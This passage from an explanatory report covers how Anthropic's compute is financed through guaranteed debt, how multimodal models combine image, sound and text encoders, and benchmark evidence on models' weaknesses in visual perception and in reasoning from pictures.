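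Separate companies, not Anthropic, borrowed most of this money. Investors committed $34.5 billion to one that buys racks of Google's TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays its lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and must then cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. A similar arrangement raised $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack defaults.

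Guarantees lowered the interest rate on the debt. The largest portion, $24 billion backed by Broadcom, pays 5.75%, while $4.5 billion without that backing pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also last in line for repayment. At 8.5%, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A moderate rise in interest rates would therefore hardly slow the company. A refusal to lend would matter much more, but Epoch AI thought a refusal unlikely in the near term because investors had accepted some direct exposure to Anthropic.

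Conditions worsened soon afterwards. Shares in chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

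Anthropic's arrangement is circular in the Bank's sense because Broadcom guarantees the debt that pays for chips it helps to supply. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom's sales would probably be falling and the racks would be hard to sell, so all the lenders' protections would weaken together. Epoch AI's case shows that lenders would finance a fast-growing developer in a rising market, but it leaves open how they would behave if the market fell.

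The hyperscalers also have less of their own money to spare. Epoch AI calculated in June that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The Bank said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. If they had to fund capital spending from cash flow alone, it could no longer grow 70% a year unless their earnings grew as fast.

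A loss of confidence could come at any time, but would reduce the supply of compute only after a delay. Anthropic's lenders have already committed their money and will release it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Unless lenders or buyers broke existing contracts, a credit freeze at the end of 2026 would mainly affect data centres due to open in 2028 and later.

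## How are images, sound and text joined in one model?

A language model can use a photograph only if the photograph's vectors relate in a useful way to the vectors for words, and more chips alone do not ensure this. Developers create this relationship in three main ways. They train an image model and a text model to produce similar vectors for matching images and text, attach an image model to a language model that is already trained, or train a single model on mixed material from the start.

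### Matching pictures with captions

OpenAI's CLIP learned to pick out the caption that belongs to a picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a vector. One takes images and the other takes text. Each training step, known as contrastive training, works like this:

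1. Take N images and their N captions.
2. Encode every image and every caption as a vector of length one.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. It is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Adjust both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones.

For image i, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

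loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s_ii ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_ij ÷ τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity of image i to caption j, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The expression in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption. The full loss averages this term over all images, does the same from captions to images, and takes the mean of the two results.

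Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1:

| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a car" | Probability of true caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 71% | 0.35 |
| Cat photo | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 71% | 0.35 |
| Car photo | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 91% | 0.09 |

The average loss is 0.26 in both directions, compared with ln 3, or 1.10, for random guessing. For the dog photo, the model still assigns 26% of the probability to "a cat" and less than 4% to "a car", so the next adjustment mainly separates dogs from cats.

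OpenAI trained on 32,768 image-caption pairs at a time, which gave each image many wrong captions that nearly fit. The team had first trained a model to write each caption word for word, but this was about twelve times less efficient because people describe the same picture in many ways.

CLIP can rank captions, but it cannot generate an answer to a question. Its loss also doesn't reward the encoder for keeping details that don't help to identify a caption. If no caption in the batch mentions how many windows a house has, the encoder can discard the number. *Words Over Pixels?*, a survey of vision in multimodal models by Jain, Vatsa and Singh, links several failures to fine detail lost during encoding.

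### Attaching an encoder to a language model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined CLIP's image encoder to an open language model, Vicuna, to make a system called LLaVA. The connection is a single matrix:

H = W × Z

Z contains the encoder's vectors, one for each patch of the image. The matrix W, called the projector, converts each vector to the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The resulting vectors, H, enter the language model alongside the tokens of the user's question, and the model processes both in the same way.

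LLaVA's training had two stages. The first trained only W, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. The second trained W and the language model together on 158,000 sample conversations, descriptions and reasoning problems. GPT-4 had written these from captions and the positions of labelled objects, without access to the images, so anything the captions and labels left out could enter the training answers only as a guess.

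This design takes little compute to train because it reuses two models that have already been trained at much greater scale. In the improved LLaVA-1.5, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector widens each vector to 5,120 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). A single matrix that did this would have about 5.2 million entries, whereas the language model has billions of parameters. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) explains that LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead of a single matrix.

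A variant called cross-attention, which DeepMind used in its Flamingo model, keeps the image vectors out of the token sequence. Extra layers inside the language model compare each text token with the image vectors and add the relevant information to the token. With 100 text tokens and 900 image vectors, this takes 90,000 comparisons, plus 10,000 among the text tokens, while putting everything in one sequence takes a million. The drawback is that the language model's ordinary layers never process the image vectors themselves.

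### Training on mixed data from the start

Meta's Chameleon (2024) represents images as tokens instead of using a projector. A separate program divides an image into small regions and replaces each with the closest of 8,192 standard codes. The model's vocabulary includes both these codes and word pieces, so a web page with pictures becomes one sequence, and the model learns to predict the next token, whether it represents text or part of an image. It can also produce images by predicting codes, which a decoder turns into pixels.

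Later models use more codes or cover more modalities. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Emu3.5 has 32,768 image codes, and AnyGPT has codes for speech and music as well as images. The paper also reports that Chameleon's training broke down about a fifth of the way through unless its engineers rescaled the vectors that the attention step compares.

Replacing an image region with a code discards detail. A choice among 8,192 codes carries 13 bits of information, while a raw 14-by-14-pixel patch in full colour takes up 4,704 bits. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the real loss is smaller than the difference between these figures, but small print can easily become harder to read. *Argus-Unified* (2026) therefore reads images as continuous vectors and uses codes only to produce them.

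Another native design passes each raw image patch through one small layer into the main model. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues call this early fusion, and call designs with a separate image encoder late fusion. They trained 457 models to compare the two designs. The models had 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The standard training mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents with pictures among the text, and 10% plain text.

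For the same training compute, early and late fusion reached about the same prediction error, with early fusion slightly ahead in small models. Early fusion also trained faster and needed fewer parameters. In both designs, the error was proportional to C^(−0.049), where C is training compute, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about 3%. The exponent for GPT-3, a text-only model, was almost the same at −0.048.

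Shukor and colleagues trained the late-fusion models from scratch too, whereas developers usually start with a pretrained encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without a pretrained encoder. The two kinds did equally well on text. On multimodal data, models without one needed about 1.6 times as much compute at the largest budget tested, but the gap was narrowing. According to the fitted curves, they will catch up at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for a recent flagship model. The gap closes first for science questions and charts, which consist largely of symbols. It closes much later for captions, screenshots and reading text in images, which depend more on vision, so a pretrained encoder still helps most with those tasks.

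Developers also have to decide when to introduce images, whether or not they use an encoder. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that had a pretrained encoder but was still trained on images from the first step, with multimodal data making up only 10% to 15% of each stage. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, found that an early start protects performance on text, while a late start with a high share of images gives lower error on captions. The late start's advantage shrinks with the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger would keep only a tenth of it, but the damage to text performance does not shrink. Their largest model had only 3.5 billion parameters, and lower caption error did not lead to better benchmark scores.

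Mixing modalities requires some extra compute. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more total compute a mixed model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. The increase is 4.7% with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% with three for every ten. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, even the larger increase amounts to a delay of about five weeks.

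### Models that also produce images

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict text token by token but produce images by diffusion, in which a model learns to remove random noise. They compared a text-only model with models trained on the same 520 billion text tokens plus about as many multimodal ones. Adding video slightly improved text prediction on one test and slightly worsened it on another, whose text was less like the training data. Captioned images worsened text prediction more, probably because captions differ in style from ordinary writing.

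Mixed training also improved answers to questions about images. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of text, captioned images or unlabelled video beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. This weakens the Effective Altruism Forum post's argument that models cannot learn from video the way they learn from text. But the experiment used small models and did not test whether they understood long events.

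Learning to generate images does not reliably help a model understand them. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) cites controlled studies in which training on understanding improved image generation, but more training on generation did not consistently improve understanding. What the model generates may partly explain the difference. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) describes a method that improves understanding by having models generate maps of depth and object boundaries as well as the original image. A model may be able to generate a plausible picture without knowing how the scene is laid out, but it needs that knowledge to generate a depth map.

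These models are also relevant to Spiegel's objection that a concept can have a different meaning in each modality. Tong and colleagues examined which groups of parameters, called experts, a mixture-of-experts model used for each kind of token. The model used largely the same experts to read images as to produce them. But most experts specialised in text, and those that handled both text and images were mainly in the later layers. The model had partly unified its representations without separate parts being trained for each task.

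Supplying large models with enough visual data is a harder problem. Tong and colleagues found that in dense models, which use every parameter for every token, the ideal ratio of visual to text data grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters would raise that ratio 51-fold. Their results for mixture-of-experts models imply an increase of only about tenfold. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, but they suggest that a shortage of visual data would become more serious as models grow.

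### How the parts work together in Qwen3-VL

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is an open model that combines an encoder, a projector and a language model. Its largest version has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), an image passes through these steps:

1. An encoder with about 400 million parameters turns the image patches into vectors.
2. A small network called the merger combines each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors into one visual token, so 576 vectors become 144 tokens.
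3. The visual tokens join the text in one sequence. In a video, a written time such as "3.0 seconds" precedes each group of frames.
4. Additional mergers take vectors from three levels of the encoder and add them to the language model's first three layers. This supplies detail that the encoder's final output may have lost, without adding tokens.
5. The language model writes its answer one token at a time.

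The Qwen team started with a finished language model and trained the combined system in four stages:

| Stage | Parts trained | Training tokens | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Merger only | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Multimodal training | All | About 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Longer inputs | All | About 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Very long inputs | All | 100 billion | 262,144 |

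The last three stages took about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. That much compute would cost roughly $0.4 million at the speed and price in the earlier training example. These figures exclude the original language model, the encoder, data preparation, experiments and later training. Even if the true cost were many times higher, adding vision would cost far less than a frontier training run.

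The team then trained the language model on text alone to imitate stronger models. This also improved its reasoning about images, so some progress in visual tasks comes from better language models rather than better vision.

Alibaba Cloud calls the successor, *Qwen3.5*, a "native vision-language model". Qwen's model card for a smaller version still lists an encoder, so the label does not mean that the encoder has been removed.

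Models process sound in much the same way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that converts a recording into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. An audio encoder then produces one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound. A separate part of the system generates speech. One encoder can also serve several modalities, as in *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), although specialised audio models still do better on some tasks, including long speech.

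### What images, sound and video cost

LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides a 336 × 336 image into 14-pixel patches, 24 in each direction, which makes 576 tokens. At one frame per second, an hour of video becomes about 2.07 million tokens, while a transcript of an hour of speech is about 12,000. The table compares these inputs, assuming each token needs about 35 kilobytes of KV cache, as in the earlier example of Kimi K2.6.

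| One hour of material | Tokens | KV cache | Attention comparisons (transcript = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 12,000 | 0.4 GB | 1 |
| Sound, 6.25 tokens a second | 22,500 | 0.8 GB | 3.5 |
| Video, one frame a second | 2,073,600 | 73 GB | 30,000 |
| The same video with 2 × 2 merging | 518,400 | 18 GB | 1,900 |
| Merged video, one frame every four seconds | 129,600 | 4.6 GB | 117 |

In the Kimi example, attention over 8,000 input tokens took a rack about 0.3 milliseconds. Since this time grows with the square of the length, the unmerged video would take about 20 seconds and cost about $2 on the same idealised rack. Merging would cut the cost to about 13 cents. These sums are small compared with a human wage, so memory is the more serious constraint. Seven users' caches, each holding an hour of unmerged video, would take as much memory as Kimi's parameters.

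Merging tokens preserves more information than deleting them. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes the usual method, which joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end into one token. A wide enough vector could hold everything from all four patches, but in practice the network learns to keep some differences and lose others, so a thin line or a small letter may disappear. *AuroraEdge-V-2B* (2026) uses cross-attention to add the original image vectors to the text tokens in an attempt to recover such details.

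Reducing the resolution or the number of frames discards information before it reaches the encoder. Wu and colleagues shrink any image larger than 1,536 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, or about 1.6 million pixels. A 12-megapixel phone photograph loses about seven-eighths of its pixels this way. Sampling ordinary video once a second drops 29 of every 30 frames and misses many events shorter than a second, such as a blink or a change in a ball's direction.

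Long videos force developers to do both. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on videos up to two hours long with a limit of 262,144 tokens. That leaves about 36 tokens for each second of a two-hour video, or a 6 × 6 grid for each frame at one frame a second. The newer Qwen3.5-Omni can take in ten hours of sound but only 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame a second. Qwen3.5 reduces the computation for long inputs by replacing some of its attention with a method that keeps a running summary of fixed size, but this summary cannot preserve every detail as videos get longer.

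### Why paired data are scarce and poor

A language model can learn from any text, because the next word is always available to check its prediction. To learn how pictures relate to words, it needs pictures paired with descriptions, and people rarely describe the pictures they publish. Radford and colleagues found that many photographs in a public collection of 100 million had titles like "20160716_113957.JPG", and only 15 million had a title or description in ordinary English. The team gathered 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, but the captions contained only about as many words as the training text of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

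Larger collections of captioned images now exist, but they still contain little text compared with text-only datasets. Shukor and colleagues drew on three billion captioned images and 6.6 trillion tokens of plain text. If captions average 20 tokens, the captions total 60 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount of plain text.

Captions also describe images poorly. "Our dog at the beach" omits the dog's posture, its distance from the water, the people behind it and almost everything else a viewer could see. A model that learns from the caption gets little or no feedback about those details. Training on more plain text does not make up for the missing details. Liew and colleagues found that a token of plain text reduced the error on captions only about 1.3% as much as a token of captioned data did.

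Developers therefore use models to write better captions. The Qwen team had an earlier vision model combine each image with its original text and describe the objects, their attributes and their positions. This can add a lot of detail, but the older model's mistakes and blind spots may pass into the new data. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, rewritten captions improved answers to questions about images but harmed text prediction more than ordinary web captions did, perhaps because their style was further from normal writing.

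Unlabelled video is far more plentiful than captioned images, and the same experiments suggest that developers can add a lot of it with little harm to a model's language ability. Captioned images were still essential for learning to understand and produce pictures, so video can supplement them but not replace them.

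## How well do current models see and hear?

Captions rarely mention how many objects a picture contains or exactly where each one is, and current models often get these details wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In results published in November 2026, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models.

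### What the consistency score measures

The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model tried every question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Six correct answers give a score of 100%, five give 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, and three or fewer give 0%. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so a single mistake in 24 tries cuts it from 100% to 33%.

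The table gives results for five models. Their release months come from *Results*, a list of scores kept by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI.

| Model | Release (2026) | Single try, all questions | Consistency, all families | Consistency, mathematics and algorithms | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
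| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

A model can lose points for consistency by failing the same questions every time rather than answering erratically. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it fails nearly the same dozen questions each time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes did. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which checks image descriptions against more than 10,000 individual facts, found a similar pattern within single answers, where models often got individual facts right but failed to get all the essential ones right in the same description.

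The 73% figure somewhat exaggerates the visual problem. Because 58% of the questions include an image, most errors would involve images even if models handled images as well as text. Two small models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also gave a third of all the wrong answers. But all five models in the table did worse on vision than on mathematics. The most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the miscounts were close to the correct number.

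Longer reasoning improves many other results but helps little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Developers therefore cannot expect to fix poor vision just by spending more on inference.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

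Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple and relatable, and a failure had to look absurd. Each variant also had to make a model fail. Four people then answered every original question without tools, and if fewer than three of them were right, the team dropped the whole family, meaning the question and its variants. A check for ambiguity and other faults removed nearly half of the remaining families.

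The test thus consists of questions that some model got wrong and most people got right. This selection raises both human accuracy and the models' error rate, which is higher than users would see on everyday questions. Even so, individual people answered only 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that in a single attempt at the full test. Reviewers attributed all the human errors to slips, not to faulty questions.

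Nobody measured how consistent people are. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each try, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 21% (0.908^16). People would probably do much better than that, because their mistakes would cluster on a few questions, but there is no reason to assume they would reach 100%. The 86% average shows that the best models still make elementary mistakes, but not that people make fewer.

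The order of difficulty is stronger evidence of a specifically visual weakness. On the original questions, before the team removed those that people found hard, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%). Models were least accurate on vision (83%) and most accurate on mathematics and algorithms (98%). The two groups' figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing questions, so the writers could not target those models' mistakes. But the team used answers from the tested models when it checked for faults and when it cut each family from five questions to four, often by dropping the variant that models got right most often. This may have lowered the models' scores somewhat.

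### Tests made only of pictures

The visual deficit looked much larger in January 2026, when *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as finding the one different pattern in a grid or following a line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The researchers also gave a shorter version to 80 children. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini trailed typical six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points.

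*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind, run on newer models. Three people had to answer each of its 2,876 questions correctly before the team accepted the question. The team removed questions that a model could answer without the picture, then those that current models had already mastered. In November 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 65.6%, even though a model needed only one correct answer in three tries at each question. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting.

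Some mistakes suggest that a model is relying on expectation instead of the image. In one comic-strip picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". All four models that Su and colleagues examined closely read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. Some questions, though, are harder than the test's description implies. One asks for the number of rings of a certain colour, and the answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. A patient person who can zoom in will find the answer, but the question requires sustained attention as well as good sight.

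GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of Humanity's First Exam correctly in one try, but solved only 65.6% of HumanSightBench in three tries. The exam includes text questions, which explains part of the gap, but the choice of questions probably matters more. Any test that leaves out questions that current models can answer will start with low scores, however good the models are. A score is therefore a poor guide to how well models see in general, though comparing two models on the same questions does show progress.

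Models have been weak at counting and judging position for some time. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on pairs of similar pictures, and gave credit only if a model got both right. The models averaged 52% on position and 56% on counting, compared with 80% on whether a particular feature was present.

### Letting a model look closer

Fairly little extra training may remove some of the deficit. PerceptionBench, a 2026 test from Moonshot, divides sight into ten skills, including counting, depth and reading text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model released in August 2026, scored 46.6% on it. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) describes training this model to zoom in on parts of an image before answering, first with 10,000 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Although the training task was to find buttons and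 other items in screenshots, the model's PerceptionBench score rose to 59.7%, with gains in all ten skills.

The researchers then changed what the zoom tool returned to the trained model. The model scored 49.9% when it received only the coordinates of the region it had selected, 52.2% when it received a crop of that region at the original size, and 59.7% when the crop was enlarged. More than half of the total gain depended on enlargement, which adds no information to the picture but spreads small details over more visual tokens. The result weakens the argument that better perception requires a new kind of model, though the trained model still got 40% of the questions wrong.

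### Spatial reasoning from pictures and from text

A picture of a room contains more information than a written description of it, yet models that explore a space through pictures do worse than models that receive the matching text. *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, a study presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, attributes the difference mainly to models' difficulty recognising which way an object faces. It also found that the models' beliefs about object locations drifted from turn to turn as the task went on. This drift was unrelated to vision and occurred at similar rates with pictures and text.

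The researchers gave three frontier models separate programs for perception and an external map of the space. The maps became more accurate for all three, but the answers improved only for models that were already capable enough, and otherwise stayed the same or got worse. The result depended on how much of the space the model had explored, since an accurate map is of little use if half the objects are missing from it. Better perception alone would therefore not close the whole gap in spatial tasks.

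### What ARC-AGI-3 can and cannot show

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them. The score on each level depends on the square of the model's efficiency relative to a person's. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%.

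When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model has to carry its own written notes from turn to turn, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their private reasoning. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

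These results are weak evidence about vision because the models do not see the games. A human player looks at a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model receives the same grid as text. The model therefore never has to tell colours apart or find the edges of an object. ARC Prize meant the games to test reasoning rather than perception. The developer Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the developer's software and no screenshots, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's own list.

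So neither the low scores in March nor the perfect score in November proves how well the models see. The games do show that a large gap between people and models can close within eight months, partly through better models and partly through a better setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July 2026 model, provides more relevant evidence about sight because it finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from images alone. But the game is famous and well documented, so the model may have known much of it in advance.

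### Hearing and long video

All of these tests use still images or text, so they are poor evidence of how well a model follows a conversation or a football match. Models such as Qwen3.5-Omni accept long recordings, but this does not show how well they understand them.

Video tests are also easy to design badly, since a model can answer many questions about a clip from a single frame. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* cites Video-Index, a 2026 collection of video tests, because it emphasizes questions that require evidence from different moments. The paper suggests training models to choose when to look as well as where. The claim that poor perception will delay AGI is therefore better supported for still images than for sound or video.

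### How fast the gap is closing

Comparing successive models from the same company on the same questions is the best available measure of progress in vision. The last column of the table gives the share of the earlier model's failures that the later model eliminated.

| Test | Earlier model (2026) | Later model (2026) | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanSightBench, all questions | GPT-5.6 Sol, July: 37.2% | GPT-6 Astra, September: 65.6% | 45% |
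| HumanSightBench, counting | GPT-5.6 Sol, July: 10.7% | GPT-6 Astra, September: 27.5% | 19% |
| Humanity's First Exam, vision consistency | GPT-6 Astra, September: 73.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November: 90.2% | 62% |
| Humanity's First Exam, vision consistency | Claude Fable 5.1, September: 30.5% | Claude Fable 5.2, November: 62.4% | 46% |

Each comparison covers less than three months. If the remaining failures on HumanSightBench kept falling by 45% about every eight weeks, the best score would pass 90% around the end of 2026. At the slower rate for counting, reaching 90% would take until early 2028.

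Two releases are weak evidence of a trend, and the exam's vision category has only 51 families, so its scores could easily be off by ten points. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, which would raise these scores faster than performance in ordinary use. But even if counting improved at half the rate used in this calculation, the best model would pass 90% in the summer of 2029.

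## Why do models reason worse from pictures than from words?

Models also lose accuracy on pictures whose content they can recognise, so better vision would not remove the whole difference between pictures and text. Researchers measure this loss by asking a model the same question twice, once in words and once with some or all of the content as an image, and call the difference in accuracy the modality gap. The same term also refers to the distance between image and text vectors inside a model, which is only one possible cause of the loss.

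### Replacing words with pictures

The cleanest test so far is *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which replaces words in exam questions with pictures of the same things. One question shows pictures in place of "cards", "aces" and "gas tank". The final set has 1,516 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with an average of 4.6 pictures per question.

A question passed screening only if an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered it correctly from the text, failed when the chosen words were missing, and succeeded again when written captions replaced the pictures. The pictures therefore contained the information needed to answer the questions, at least for that model.

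All 42 models in the study did worse with pictures, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, a small open model. Across nine models that the team examined more closely, accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by around 20 with more than one. The loss also appeared in 73 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.1 points and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B lost 32.9.

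Two controls narrow down the cause. In the first, the team restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size, because pictures take up more tokens than words. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score, so longer input was not the problem. In the second, the images showed the missing words in print instead of the objects.

| Model | Words as text | Words printed in images | Pictures of the objects |
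|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning version | 88.9% | 87.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

For seven of the nine models, including the first five in the table, between 72% and 95% of the loss appeared only with pictures of objects. These models read printed words through the image encoder fairly well but have more trouble getting from a picture of an object to the concept. LLaVA-OV-7B and one other weak model failed mainly at reading printed words.

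Some of the loss may come from ambiguous pictures. Two people were asked which of four concepts each of 213 pictures showed, and they were right 92% and 89% of the time. If their mistakes were spread evenly, 32% to 41% of questions averaging 4.6 pictures would contain at least one that a person got wrong. The true share is probably lower, because the mistakes clustered in specialised subjects and the rest of the question usually helps. Nobody tested people on the complete questions, so they might also lose a few points when words are replaced with pictures, as the best models do.

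Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, while other models lost 25.5. The two groups also differ in other ways, but the comparison holds within a single family, where Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points and its reasoning version lost 10.9. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by a similar amount for the 8-billion-parameter version.

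Among older open models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gap between reasoning from words and from pictures that was only 2.8 points smaller. Compute explained only a quarter of the variation between models. If that relationship held and compute kept growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, the gap would shrink by about 2 points a year.

### Do image vectors and text vectors fail to match?

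One explanation is that the language model cannot properly use a picture's vectors because they are arranged differently from those of words. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) connects this idea to a 2022 finding by Liang and colleagues. In models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, image vectors and caption vectors stay in separate regions of the space they share. Liang and colleagues attributed this separation to the encoders' random starting values and the training process. Schrodi and colleagues later attributed it to the data, in which a picture contains more information than its caption.

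The separation between image and caption vectors can be harmless. Suppose every image vector has 0.5 in one coordinate and every caption vector has −0.5 there. This lowers every image–caption similarity by 0.25. CLIP's loss depends only on how the similarities compare with one another, so the constant cancels out and the model still picks the right caption. It is more serious if the images and words are arranged differently among themselves, for example if the word "cat" is close to "dog" but pictures of cats are far from pictures of dogs.

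In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations, whichever modality they learn from. As evidence, they showed that alignment between models' representations was rising. They measured alignment by checking whether the items closest to a given item in one model were also closest to it in the other. If the hypothesis is right, scale should gradually remove the mismatch between modalities without special effort.

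Later work is less encouraging. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that models can appear to converge for unrelated reasons, such as having longer vectors. Gideoni and colleagues argue that image and text models will never fully converge, because things that look alike often have different descriptions, and things that look different often have similar ones. In their data, two city photographs have a similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44. Two captions about small birds on branches have a similarity of 0.97, while the photographs score −0.06. Across a large collection of captioned photographs, similarity scores from an image model and a text model differed roughly 2.5 times as much as scores from two image models.

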